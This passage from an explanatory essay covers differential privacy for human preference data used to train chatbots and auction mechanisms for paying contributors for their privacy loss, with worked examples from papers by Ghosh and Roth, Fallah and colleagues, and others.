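apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that, for strong privacy and enough data, no method can improve on this rate. The shortfall shrinks with n rather than with its square root because, under the penalty, it depends on the square of the error in the reward model. In their analysis, n randomised comparisons are worth only n × ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² clean ones, so the factors of 4.7 and 17 apply here as well.

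Wu and colleagues tested the method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The model's win rate was 0.538 before preference training. After training, it was 0.530 at ε = 0.1, 0.554 at ε = 0.5 and 0.607 at ε = 2. The training did not help at ε = 0.1, which is unsurprising because the formula makes the whole dataset equivalent to about 97 clean comparisons at that level.

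Direct preference optimisation without privacy reached 0.704, but the gap between this and the private results may overstate the loss caused by privacy noise. The private runs also used a different method, with a separate reward model and a deliberately cautious scoring rule, and Wu and colleagues report no run of that method without privacy.

### Protecting a person costs more

Most contractors make far more than one comparison. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied the case where the developer promises a given ε to each person, not to each choice. With randomised response, someone who makes m comparisons must randomise each at ε/m. The paper's error bound for this method grows with the square root of m, so asking each person for more comparisons can make the reward model worse.

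One of their experiments had 1,800 users with 50 comparisons each. At ε = 8 per user, each choice gets only ε = 0.16, and the computer reports the truth with probability 0.54. By the formula, the 90,000 reports are worth about 570 clean comparisons. If the developer had asked each user for a single comparison at ε = 8, the reports would have been worth almost 1,800. At ε = 3, the figures are roughly 80 for 50 comparisons per user and 1,475 for one. A buyer who promises user-level protection through randomised response should therefore recruit many people and ask each for very few comparisons.

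Zhang and colleagues propose a central method that makes better use of contributions of many comparisons. During training, the developer averages the model updates from each person's comparisons, leaves out people whose averages lie far from the rest, and adds noise to the overall average. A person's average varies less as she contributes more comparisons, so the developer can add less noise. For a fixed total number of comparisons, however, spreading them over more people still reduces the noise. On a dataset of Reddit summaries at ε = 8, the noise was 0.086 with five comparisons per person and 0.189 with 50.

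They tested the method on those summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. At ε = 3, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the method won 39 percent of comparisons against the same model before preference training, and every other private method they tried scored below 50 percent. At ε = 8, the model trained with their method won 63 percent. So the training helped only at an ε high enough that an observer could, in principle, become almost certain about a contributor. More people would help, since 1,800 is few by commercial standards, but the experiment doesn't show how many a developer would need.

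### Cheaper protection for a single choice

Jiang and colleagues got much better results with a weaker privacy guarantee. Their method, PrivDPO, gives label-level protection during direct preference optimisation. Reversing one choice changes the resulting model update only along a single line, which depends on the text of the prompt and answers. The developer can therefore hide the choice by randomising one number, the size and direction of the step along that line, instead of adding noise to billions of parameters.

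For instance, suppose ordinary training would take a step of 0.4 towards the chosen answer. At ε = 1, PrivDPO takes a step of 0.98 with probability 0.73 and a step of −1.18 with probability 0.27. This is in effect randomised response, with the step sizes corrected so that the average is still 0.4. If the contributor had chosen the other answer, the two steps would have had their probabilities swapped, so anyone who sees the step learns no more about the choice than ε = 1 allows.

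Jiang and colleagues trained models on the 161,000 comparisons of the Anthropic dataset and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred, on comparisons held back from training. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In the table, "flipped labels" means randomised response without any correction.

| Model | Flipped labels, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Flipped labels, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | No protection |
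|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, privacy protection lowered the accuracy of the two newer models by a little over one percentage point. Differences of that size are uncertain, because most results come from a single run and Jiang and colleagues estimate that accuracy varies by about one point between runs. The advantage over flipped labels is also partly due to a weak baseline, since Chowdhury and colleagues had already shown how to correct a reward model for the flips.

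These results suggest that a buyer gives up little by accepting label-level protection, at least if the buyer is a developer with a large dataset. But PrivDPO doesn't hide the choices from the developer, and it assumes that the prompts are public. The guarantee also covers only one pass through the data, so training for three passes at ε = 1 each would give ε = 3. The privacy losses from Nadia's 300 comparisons would add up in the same way.

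### Protecting the prompt as well

The usual way to protect a whole record is DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence on every update and then adds noise to all the parameters. Jiang and colleagues tried it on the Qwen model with the same data. Even at ε = 16, it reached only 55 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent without protection, and training took six times as long.

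Cho and Sun reduced the noise by training far fewer parameters. They left a two-billion-parameter Gemma model unchanged and used DP-SGD only to fit a single layer on top, which served as the reward model. To answer a question, the unchanged Gemma model writes several candidates and the private reward model picks the best. This step uses the private data only through the finished reward model, so it causes no further privacy loss. In theory, privacy adds a term of order d/(n²ε²) to the ordinary shortfall of order d/n, and the added term is comparatively small once n is well above 1/ε².

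With 32,000 records from the Anthropic dataset, Cho and Sun's reward model matched people's choices in 58.9 percent of test comparisons at ε = 0.5, 59.4 percent at ε = 1 and 59.7 percent at ε = 2. Two methods that trained the chatbot itself under differential privacy scored between 52 and 53 percent. The gap is hard to interpret because Cho and Sun judged those methods by which answer the chatbot gave the higher total probability, a measure that tends to favour short answers regardless of what people prefer. The reward model's own scores barely rise with ε, which suggests that the small size of the trained layer limited accuracy more than the noise did.

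Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, used private preference records to produce artificial ones. They sorted people's comparisons into groups with similar tastes and fitted a differentially private reward model to each group. A language model then wrote several answers to each of a set of public prompts, and one of the reward models picked the best and the worst. The resulting pairs can train any number of models by any method without further privacy loss, so a buyer could pay contributors once for their privacy loss and reuse the data indefinitely.

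At ε = 2, a Pythia model trained on the artificial pairs had a win rate of 56.5 percent on the Anthropic dataset, with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 37.0 percent for the same model trained on the real data. Noise is unlikely to have improved people's judgments, so the higher win rate probably came from the newly written answers being better than those in the original dataset. If so, we can infer little from the win rate about how well the artificial pairs preserved the contributors' preferences.

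### When ε and the harm come apart

Setting a price of v times ε assumes that ε measures what a contributor loses. Ligett and Roth (2018) found a problem with this assumption in *Take it or Leave it*. Suppose a researcher stops Nadia on the street and offers her $100 to take part in a survey, promising ε-differential privacy both for her answer and for her decision to take part. The ε describes the researcher's procedure, so it is the same whether she accepts or refuses.

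If v is $200 and ε is 1, the formula puts her privacy cost at $200 whether she accepts or refuses. She loses $100 overall if she accepts and $200 if she refuses, so she should accept. By the same reasoning, she should accept even one cent, and she would have lost $200 merely by being asked. Ligett and Roth call this a "paradox" of differential privacy, since people are unlikely to sell their data for arbitrarily small payments.

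The paradox disappears if the price depends on the difference that her decision makes. Ghosh and Roth's derivation compares her future with and without her data in the dataset, and if she refuses, the researcher has no answer of hers to use. Ligett and Roth therefore give the procedure two values of ε, one for the stage that uses people's decisions to accept or refuse and one for the stage that uses their answers. Someone who refuses loses no privacy in the second stage. Their survey method, which builds on this division, is discussed later, along with the problem that a refusal can itself reveal information. A developer who pays for preference data can make the same division and base the payment on the ε of the stage that uses the contributor's stated preferences.

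A harder problem is that Ghosh and Roth derive v times ε only as an approximate upper limit on a contributor's expected loss. Her actual loss may be far smaller. Suppose Nadia's computer randomises ten choices about abortion at ε = 1 each, for a total of ε = 10. The guarantee would let an observer's odds that she opposes legal abortion change by a factor of up to 22,000. Yet even if all ten reports favour the disapproving answer, those odds rise only by a factor of 6.4, because each choice is weak evidence of her views even before it is randomised.

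Ligett and Roth summarise several proposals for handling this. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky assume only that a person's cost is at most some multiple of ε. Xiao would measure how much the result reveals about a person on average, which requires assumptions about the population. Chen and colleagues let the cost depend on the actual result. These measures can follow the harm more closely, but they lack the main attraction of ε, which is that a buyer can calculate it from the procedure alone, before collecting any data.

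A buyer who pays the ceiling leaves nobody worse off if v is right, but he will often overpay. He may also reject people as too expensive when they would gladly have contributed for less. He could avoid this by defining v as the harm a contributor expects per unit of ε on a particular project, but then he would have to ask her again for each project. Only she knows how much harm she expects, and she has a reason to exaggerate it.

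## Auctions for buying privacy

An auction can remove a contributor's reason to exaggerate how much she minds losing privacy. If her bid decides only whether she sells, and other people's bids set the price, she gains nothing by exaggerating. Ghosh and Roth applied this old idea to privacy, which is awkward to buy this way because the amount a buyer needs from each seller depends on how many other people sell.

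### One choice and one secret number

In Ghosh and Roth's model, each of n people holds one bit of data, which here records whether she prefers answer A to answer B. The buyer wants to know how many people prefer A. Each person also has a privacy valuation v that only she knows, and her cost is v times ε, as before.

A trusted administrator runs the auction. The administrator already holds the bits, as a hospital holds its patients' records, or can check them, for instance with a blood test. People can therefore lie about v but not about the bit. (Nobody can check a preference this way, which is a separate problem.) The administrator collects the bids, decides whose bits to use, and adds noise to the result. The buyer sees only the noisy estimate and the total bill. For now, we also assume that the bids reveal nothing sensitive, so people need to be paid only for the use of their bits.

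Ghosh and Roth want the auction to be individually rational, meaning that each seller's payment at least covers her cost, and truthful, meaning that no seller can gain by bidding anything other than her real v, whatever the others bid. They compare their auctions with envy-free ones, in which no seller would prefer another's payment and privacy loss to her own. When all sellers give up the same ε, envy-freeness means they all receive the same price.

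### How much privacy an estimate needs

An estimate is accurate within k votes if it falls less than k votes from the true total at least two-thirds of the time. Ghosh and Roth prove that any differentially private procedure accurate within αn/4 votes must impose a privacy loss of at least 1/(αn) on at least (1 − α)n of the n people. With 1,000 people and α = 0.1, an estimate accurate within 25 votes requires at least 900 people to lose at least 0.01 each.

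To see why, suppose that more than 100 people each lose less than 0.01. At least 50 of them must have made the same choice, say B. Consider a second dataset where 50 of these people chose A instead, so the true total is 50 higher. Privacy losses add up, so switching 50 people's choices can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^(50 × 0.01), or about 1.65. On the original data, the estimate falls within 25 votes of the old total at least two-thirds of the time. On the second dataset, it must still fall there at least 40 percent of the time, since 0.667/1.65 is 0.40. All of those estimates are more than 25 votes below the new total, so the procedure misses more than a third of the time on the second dataset and isn't accurate.

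The same steps work for any n and α, because the privacy losses of the αn/2 people whose bits change always add up to less than 1/2. Random sampling doesn't avoid this result, because everyone who could have been in the sample loses some privacy, even those the administrator doesn't pick.

The theorem also implies that the buyer must pay at least enough to cover the privacy costs of the 900 people with the lowest v, at 0.01 times v each. If everyone's v were $200, that would come to $1,800. When valuations differ, only a buyer who knew all of them could hope to pay just this minimum.

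Ghosh and Roth also give a simple method that uses up almost as little privacy. The administrator counts the A's among (1 − α)n people, adds half the number of people left out, and adds random noise with an average size of αn. Each person counted has a privacy loss of 1/(αn), and the others have none. Two-thirds of the time, the estimate is within about 1.6αn votes of the truth, because the guess for the missing people is off by at most 0.5αn and the noise stays below 1.1αn.

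The gap between the method and the theoretical minimum is described as a small constant factor, but it is considerable in money. To get within 25 votes of the true count, the method needs data from 985 people at an ε of about 0.064 each. At $200 per unit of ε, this costs about $12,600, seven times the minimum.

The buyer now has to buy the same quantity of one good from each of k people, which is a fairly ordinary problem except that the quantity depends on k. The method keeps the noise about as large as the number of people left out, n − k, so each seller's ε is 1/(n − k). Each additional seller therefore raises the privacy loss, and the cost, of all the others.

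### FairQuery, for a fixed budget

FairQuery is Ghosh and Roth's auction for a buyer who has a budget B and wants the most accurate estimate it can buy. It has four steps:

1. Sort the bids from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest bidder would accept an equal share of the budget, that is, for which v_k/(n − k) ≤ B/k.
3. Count the A's among the k lowest bidders, add (n − k)/2 for everyone else, and add noise with an average size of n − k.
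4. Pay each of the k sellers either B/k or v_(k+1)/(n − k), whichever is less. The second amount is what the next bidder would have needed for the same privacy loss.

Suppose ten people value privacy at $1, $2 and so on up to $10 per unit of ε, and the buyer has $12.

| Sellers (k) | ε for each seller | Cost to the k-th seller | Equal share of $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/5 | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| 6 | 1/4 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
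| 7 | 1/3 | $2.33 | $1.71 |
| 8 | 1/2 | $4.00 | $1.50 |

Six people can sell, because the sixth needs $1.50 and her share is $2, while a seventh would need $2.33 and get only $1.71. The seventh person would have accepted $1.75 for a loss of 1/4, so each of the six sellers gets $1.75 instead of $2, and the buyer spends $10.50. The four people who value privacy most don't sell, and the administrator guesses that two of them prefer A. If four of the six sellers prefer A, the estimate is 4 + 2 = 6, plus noise. The noise averages four votes, so nobody would run this auction with ten people, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands.

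The person with a valuation of $6 makes a profit of 25 cents and can't increase it by changing her bid. If she bids $6.90, she is still sixth and still gets $1.75, because the seventh bid sets the price. If she bids $7.50, the person at $7 takes her place and she loses her 25 cents. Lowering her bid changes nothing. The person with a valuation of $7 could get in by bidding $5.50, but the next bid would then be $6 and the price would fall to $1.50, which is less than her cost of $1.75. When the equal share B/k sets the price instead, a seller can't raise it by changing her bid either.

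FairQuery gives the best accuracy for the budget among truthful, individually rational and envy-free auctions that buy the same ε from every seller. This holds for every set of valuations, not just on average. In the example, an auction with seven sellers would have to pay the seventh at least $2.33 and, to be envy-free, pay the other six the same price. The total would be at least $16.33, which exceeds the budget.

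A buyer who knew everyone's valuation could pay each person exactly her cost and buy from seven sellers for $9.33. The six sellers in FairQuery lose privacy worth $5.25 to them and receive $10.50, so half of the buyer's money goes toward getting honest bids. Ghosh and Roth chose envy-free auctions as their benchmark because researchers commonly use them when the buyer knows nothing about how bids are distributed. They leave open whether a better benchmark exists.

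### MinCostAuction, for a fixed accuracy

A buyer with an accuracy target instead of a budget knows in advance how many sellers, k, he needs. In MinCostAuction, the k lowest bidders sell their data, and the buyer pays each of them what the next-lowest bidder would have needed to sell. This is a form of the Vickrey auction, in which the best losing bid sets the price.

Suppose the buyer wants an estimate for 1,000 people that is accurate within 40 votes. He can leave out 25 people, so he needs 975 sellers at an ε of 0.04. If valuations are spread evenly up to $200, the 976th lowest is about $195. Each seller gets 0.04 times that, or about $7.81, and the buyer pays about $7,600 in total.

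No other truthful, individually rational and envy-free auction that always buys the same ε from 975 people can guarantee a smaller bill. Suppose one did, and paid some seller $7 where MinCostAuction pays $7.81. If her cost rose to $7.40, the auction would have to drop her. Otherwise it would have to pay her at least $7.40, and someone with her original cost could have got that price by lying. To still have 975 sellers, it would have to buy from someone else, whose cost is at least $7.81. Because it is envy-free, it would then have to pay every seller at least $7.81.

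Under this method, the total paid for privacy depends on the percentage error, not on the number of people. With 10,000 people and the same 4 percent error, the buyer needs 9,750 sellers at an ε of 0.004. Each gets about 78 cents, so the total is still about $7,600. A large developer could therefore give everyone strong protection without spending more on privacy, though total wages would rise with the number of contributors.

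The price depends heavily on how much the people who never sell value their privacy. If the 25 people left out valued theirs at $2,000 instead of a little under $200, each seller's payment would rise to $80 and the total to $78,000, even though the sellers' own valuations had not changed.

### Different privacy losses for different people

Ghosh and Roth's auctions work even if the buyer has no idea how much money people will ask for. A developer that has run many projects would have some idea. Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, assume that the buyer knows how people's valuations of their privacy are distributed, but not any particular person's valuation. Their mechanism buys more privacy from people who mind losing it less.

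The difficulty is getting those people to report their valuations honestly. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between $100 and $200 per unit of ε, and the buyer wants an ε of 0.2 from people below $150 and 0.1 from the rest. He can offer $20 for 0.1 and $35 for 0.2. Someone with a valuation of $120 makes $11 on the larger sale and $8 on the smaller one, so she picks the larger. Someone at $180 makes $2 on the smaller sale and would lose $1 on the larger. The two offers are equally good for someone at $150.

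These prices follow from a general rule. Leaving aside any benefit she gets from the estimate itself, a person with valuation v receives

payment = v × ε(v) + ∫ ε(z) dz, with z running from v upwards

The payment covers a person's cost plus a profit, which is the privacy loss ε assigned at each valuation v above hers, added up over all those valuations. For someone with a valuation of $120, the cost is 0.2 × $120 = $24 and the profit is 0.2 × $30 + 0.1 × $50 = $11. This rule gives people a reason to report their valuations truthfully only if ε never rises with v.

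When the buyer increases ε for people at some valuation, he therefore has to pay more to everyone below it as well, because they could have claimed the higher valuation. Fallah and colleagues capture this in a person's virtual cost, or virtual privacy sensitivity:

ψ(v) = v + F(v)/f(v)

F(v) is the share of people with valuations below v, and f(v) is the density of people at v. The second term is the extra profit the buyer must leave to people with lower valuations. In the example, ψ is 2v − 100, so it ranges from $100 for the person who minds least to $300 for the one who minds most. The average of ε times ψ over everyone is $27.50, which equals the average payment under the two offers.

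The buyer can now choose each person's ε as if her privacy cost him ψ per unit. He balances the squared error of his estimate against the sum of everyone's ψ times ε. The estimate is a weighted average of people's data plus noise, and each person's weight is proportional to her ε. In the best solution, people whose ψ is above a cutoff sell nothing, and below the cutoff ε falls linearly as ψ rises. Fallah and colleagues prove this assuming that ψ always rises with v, which holds for many common distributions, including the normal.

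Small differences in valuation can greatly change how much the buyer uses each person's data. Fallah and colleagues give an example with two people whose valuations lie between 1 and 2, on a scale that measures money and squared error in the same units. If the valuations are 1.5 and 1.6, the researchers' formula sets ε at 1.11 for the first person and 0.68 for the second, and the first person's data gets 62 percent of the weight. If the valuations are 1 and 1.5, the buyer uses only the first person's data.

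In Fallah and colleagues' model, contributors also benefit from an accurate estimate, as patients might from a medical study, and the buyer deducts this benefit from their payments. The deduction makes little sense for a commercial chatbot, which people can use whether or not they contributed. Removing it raises the payments but doesn't change the best ε for each person.

The mechanism needs stronger assumptions than FairQuery. Honesty is in a person's interest only on average, and only if the others are honest too. More seriously, Fallah and colleagues assume that people's data is unrelated to their valuations. This lets the buyer ignore people whose data is expensive without biasing the estimate. Ghosh and Roth's error limit holds no matter how the people who don't sell would have answered, but it requires the buyer to purchase from almost everyone. If opponents of legal abortion mind disclosure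 more than supporters do, Fallah and colleagues' buyer would underestimate the number of opponents, and his error formula wouldn't reflect this bias.

### How much does a personal ε gain?

In *Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints*, Zhang, Beltran and Liu (2020) criticise FairQuery for giving every seller the same ε, because this protects some people more than they need and so adds unnecessary noise. More recent work suggests this loss is usually modest. In *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, Cyffers and Ziani (2026) took people's limits on ε as given and compared two ways of estimating an average. One was the best known weighted average, in which each person can have a different ε. The other was a simple rule that picks one ε, drops everyone who demands more protection than it gives, and treats the rest alike.

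If some of the data is public and everyone else has the same limit, the simple rule's squared error is at most twice that of the weighted average. The ratio comes close to two only for particular mixtures, such as 10,000 people at an ε of 0.001 and 12 public records. With two different limits, the ratio is at most four. With many limits, it can grow as the square of the logarithm of the number of people, but Cyffers and Ziani showed this using a specially constructed case. Each limit was half the one before and twice as many people had it, so every possible cutoff left about the same amount of noise.

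Using everyone's full ε can make an estimate less accurate. If 9,900 people have an ε limit of 0.01 and 100 people have a limit of 1, weighting each person in proportion to their limit gives the 100 people about half the total weight. The typical error is then about 2.6 percentage points. Using an ε of 0.01 and equal weight for everyone reduces it to about 1.5 points.

Cyffers and Ziani's results cover accuracy, though, and leave out payments. A buyer in Fallah and colleagues' setting has a second reason to vary ε, which is to buy less privacy from the people who charge most for it. How much this saves compared with FairQuery depends on the distribution of valuations. Cyffers and Ziani's results still suggest that a developer who finds personal privacy levels hard to explain or audit would probably lose little accuracy by offering everyone the same level.

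### Central and local collection

Fallah and colleagues work out the best mechanism for both central and local privacy. With central collection, a person's ε is proportional to her weight in the average. With local collection, the buyer gives less weight to noisier reports, so someone who sells an ε of 1 gets about 89 times the weight of someone who sells 0.1, compared with ten times under central collection.

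For any given set of privacy losses, the buyer's estimate is at least as accurate with central collection, so he never does worse by choosing it. Fallah and colleagues show that some contributors nonetheless lose less privacy under local collection, even though the buyer has extra noise to make up for. When one person's virtual cost is somewhat higher than everyone else's, the buyer purchases nothing from her under local collection, because her report would be so noisy that it would add little to the estimate. Under central collection he still buys a little, because dropping her would raise the other people's weights, and with them their privacy losses and payments.

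Like the earlier comparison of the two, this one leaves out whatever people would charge for letting the platform see their true choices.

Zhang, Beltran and Liu object to pricing by ε alone for a similar reason. In Ghosh and Roth's model, a person's price falls towards zero as the administrator adds noise. Zhang, Beltran and Liu think many people want to be paid for handing over their data, however well the buyer protects it. In their auction, each person sets a limit on ε and a price. The buyer either respects the limit and pays the price or does without that person's data. Offering more protection than the person asked for doesn't lower the price. This auction seems to fit Outlier's contractors better, since the platform sees their raw judgments in any case.

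### From one bit to a reward model

A developer couldn't use any of these auctions for preference data as they stand. *VickreyFeedback* (2024) comes closest in subject, since it treats building a preference dataset as a purchasing problem. But the buyer pays for answers written by language models, commercial models judge which answer is better, and the costs depend on the length of the text rather than on any loss of privacy.

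Developers want a trained model rather than a count. *Striking a Balance* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2023) extends Fallah and colleagues' approach to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from several features. This is close to preference training, because if a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, the Bradley-Terry formula is a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. Cho and Sun trained a reward model of this type, a single layer on top of an unchanged language model.

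In the mechanism from *Striking A Balance*, each seller has a weight in the training, and her weight times a common factor can't exceed her ε. The buyer balances the model's error rate on new cases against what he pays, again using virtual costs. He can't simply choose the weights that fit the sellers' data best, because a model that relies heavily on a few cheap sellers will do badly on everyone else. The training therefore includes one penalty for uneven weights and another for noise. *Striking A Balance* also finds that the budget needed for a given error rate stays bounded as the number of sellers grows, because the buyer can pick the cheaper ones. The paper says that its model, unlike Fallah and colleagues', allows valuations and data to be related. The mechanism was tested on medical records of breast cancer patients, which a hospital can verify, so the test provides little evidence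 of how well it would work with opinions.

Each seller in that mechanism supplies one record, but Nadia has 300 comparisons. To protect the whole set, the auction must treat her as one seller and limit her total influence on the model, which makes her extra comparisons worth less to the buyer. She would also need to submit separate bids for abortion and pasta, but Fallah and colleagues' rule relies on each person having only one private number. They note that more private numbers would make the design problem multi-dimensional, and they don't attempt it. The prompts are also hard to price because they are written in natural language. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (Zhang, Beltrán and Liu, 2023) found that most research on data prices deals with tables, and that natural language needs new pricing methods.

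In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an auction for federated learning, where each person's device trains a shared model on her own data and sends back only the changes to the model. The auction is for people who hold many records and sell repeatedly. In each round of training, people bid to sell some ε, a broker decides how much to buy from each, and the devices add noise to match. Finding the best bids gets harder as the number of bidders grows, so Sun and colleagues summarise everyone else's behaviour in a single number and use a neural network to set the purchases and payments. They train the network to keep the gain from lying small, so the auction is only approximately truthful, whereas Ghosh and Roth proved that theirs was exactly truthful.

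Sun and colleagues report that their auction brings in more revenue than competing auctions and leaves less to gain from lying. But they tested it on standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, which contain no human preferences or real privacy valuations. The noise protects one record at a time rather than everything a person holds, and the broker would have to keep a running total of each person's privacy loss over the rounds.

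### Several buyers and repeated sales

Ghosh and Roth left open how to handle markets with several buyers and requests that keep arriving over time. Because privacy losses add up, Nadia can't know her privacy cost when she signs up unless she knows how many developers will train on her choices. *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (2024) models users deciding whether to join a platform that resells their data, where each user's privacy cost depends on how many buyers get it. The price of the data affects how much buyers purchase, and therefore the users' privacy costs. A platform could avoid the problem by selling copies of a single private set of artificial comparisons, like Gao and Yang's.

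Competition between platforms doesn't necessarily help contributors. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) models platforms that offer a user services in return for her data and sell what they learn to a third party. When two platforms compete for a user who insists on a minimum amount of noise, she can end up no better off than if she had shared nothing.

Contractors also join projects at different times, and few would wait months for an auction to close. *Online Mechanism Design for Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2024) describes a mechanism in which sellers arrive one by one. Each seller states her valuation, the buyer immediately pays her and promises an ε, and she hands over her data only after that. The mechanism is truthful and individually rational, and its results approach the best possible as the number of sellers grows.

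It is harder to keep bids truthful when the same person takes part in more than one auction. In a single auction, Nadia can safely bid her true valuation of $6, because the seventh bid sets her price. If the buyer keeps the bids, he can offer her $1.50 next time instead of $1.75, knowing she would accept it. She has a reason to overstate her valuation from the start if she expects this. An administrator could prevent this by hiding the bids from the buyer or deleting them after each auction. The administrator may have to do so anyway, since a high bid on a project about antidepressants could suggest that the bidder takes them.

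## When a person's asking price is itself revealing

Suppose 10 percent of contributors to a project about depression take antidepressants. Of those who do, 60 percent would bid more than $500 per unit of ε, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. If Nadia bids $600, the chance that she takes antidepressants rises from 10 to 40 percent before she has judged any answers.

Asking prices can reveal private information even when no sale takes place. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (2012) gives the example of a database of HIV results, in which people without the virus might ask $1 for their record and people with it $1,000. Anyone who requests a quote can then make a good guess at who has HIV. Bids can also reveal the result of a whole survey. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), a review by Pai and Roth, notes that if bids fall into a low cluster and a high one, the size of the high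 cluster is already a rough estimate of how many people have the condition. People who foresee this may misstate their valuations, which could bias the result.

Some evidence suggests that people's asking prices reveal private facts about them. Huberman, Adar and Fine (2005), in *Valuating privacy*, ran auctions in which people named a price for revealing a fact about themselves to a group (their weight or age, according to Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007). The price depended heavily on how desirable the person's trait was compared with the rest of the group. But a high price doesn't always mean that someone has something to hide. In the experiment in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, people's dislike of sharing for its own sake ranged from nothing to $5 per demographic fact, and mattered more than worry about how a firm would use the answer. A survey of patients,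 *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, found that sicker people were only slightly more likely to keep things from their clinicians. A bid for pasta comparisons probably reveals nothing. But a buyer can't know in advance how much the bids on a given project will reveal, so the theory starts from the worst case.

### Protecting the bid as well as the answer

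In the auctions described so far, the buyer pays people only for the use of their answers. Ghosh and Roth also define a stricter model, in which a person's data is the pair (b, v), where b is her choice and v is her privacy valuation. The mechanism is ε-differentially private for her only if changing her choice, her valuation or both changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The output is what the buyer sees, here the estimate and the total bill.

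FairQuery fails this test. In the ten-person example, six people sold their data for a total of $10.50. A buyer who knows that six people sold can work out from the total that the seventh person bid exactly $7, although she sold nothing and wasn't paid. The later auctions by Fallah and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues don't compensate people for revealing their valuations either.

### The Ghosh-Roth theorem

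Ghosh and Roth prove an impossibility result for the stricter model. It applies to direct revelation mechanisms, which ask each person to state her valuation. If valuations can be arbitrarily large, no individually rational mechanism of this kind can protect the valuations, keep total payments finite and estimate a count among n people with an error smaller than n/2. A buyer who guessed n/2 without asking anyone would be off by at most n/2.

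The proof first shows that any useful estimate uses up a minimum amount of privacy. Take 1,000 people and a mechanism that is accurate within 499 votes at least two-thirds of the time. Whatever the data, the estimate must land either in the lower half of the range or in the upper half at least 50 percent of the time. Say it is the lower half, so the chance of an estimate in the upper half is at most 1/2. Now change everyone's choice to A. The true count is 1,000, so an accurate estimate must land in the upper half at least 2/3 of the time. Privacy losses add up, so

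2/3 ≤ e^(sum of all ε) × 1/2

and the losses must sum to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. This holds no matter how highly people value their privacy.

An individually rational mechanism pays each person at least their valuation v times their privacy loss ε, so the total payment is at least about 0.29 times the lowest valuation. If everyone's valuation were at least $1 million, the total would be at least about $288,000.

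Differential privacy then makes this minimum apply to every other set of valuations. If an event has probability zero on one set of inputs, its probability on any other set can be at most zero times a power of e, which is still zero. A bill under $288,000 is therefore impossible even if all 1,000 people would sell for a dollar. The same argument works with valuations of $1 billion, or any larger number, so no finite bill is possible.

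### Why a cap doesn't solve the problem

The proof doesn't apply if valuations have an upper limit. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* shows how to hide valuations in that case by adding noise to the price. If the limit is $200 per unit of ε, the seller of the database could add noise averaging $400 to the total price and pay everyone double, half for what the answer reveals and half for what the price reveals. But this doesn't give anyone a reason to state her valuation honestly, and a higher limit requires more noise.

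The bigger problem is that a buyer can't limit how much people mind losing privacy. He can only refuse to pay more, and then the people who mind most stay away. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers about abortion and 400 of them prefer the disapproving one. Those 400 have valuations spread evenly between $0 and $400 per unit of ε, and the other 600 have valuations spread evenly between $0 and $100. The buyer caps valuations at $200 per unit and offers everyone $20 for an ε of 0.1. All 600 accept, but only 200 of the 400 do, so 25 percent of the sellers prefer the disapproving answer, compared with 40 percent of the full group. A reward model fitted to the sellers' choices would put the approving answer 1.10 points ahead, instead of the correct 0.41.

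Ghosh and Roth call this solution "unsatisfying" because the auction was meant to avoid such bias. The buyer also can't measure the bias, since he never sees the choices of the people who refused. In the example, refusing also reveals a person's preference, because everyone who turns down $20 prefers the disapproving answer. Ordinary piece rates also bias the data and reveal the preferences of people who refuse whenever valuations and answers are correlated.

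The mechanism in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2011) guarantees ε-differential privacy to everyone, but guarantees full reimbursement only to people whose privacy costs are below a threshold. Someone far above the threshold is not paid enough to cover her loss.

### Hiding the payments doesn't help

Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, found two gaps in this result. First, the proof infers that an outcome with probability zero on one set of inputs has probability zero on all of them, which fails under the looser form of differential privacy that allows a tiny extra probability δ. Second, Ghosh and Roth assume that the buyer sees the total bill. An administrator who kept all payments secret could ask each person for her valuation v, pay her exactly v times ε and publish only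 a noisy count. This would be accurate and individually rational, with finite payments, but it wouldn't be truthful, because people could raise their pay by reporting a higher valuation.

Nissim and colleagues therefore add a very weak honesty requirement, that people who don't care about privacy at all must have no reason to lie about it. Payments must also be finite when everyone is indifferent to privacy, and anyone whose data noticeably changes the published count must suffer a loss that grows without limit as her valuation of privacy rises. Under these conditions, no individually rational mechanism can reliably tell a population in which everyone chose A from one in which everyone chose B, even if outsiders see only the count.

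To prove it, let P be the most that the mechanism pays anyone, on average, when everyone is indifferent to privacy. Suppose Nadia is indifferent. She has no privacy cost, so she would claim an enormous valuation L if that paid her more than telling the truth. So a claim of L must also pay at most P. Now suppose her valuation really is L, and L is so large that P wouldn't compensate her for any noticeable effect of her data on the count. Because the mechanism is individually rational, her data must have almost no effect.

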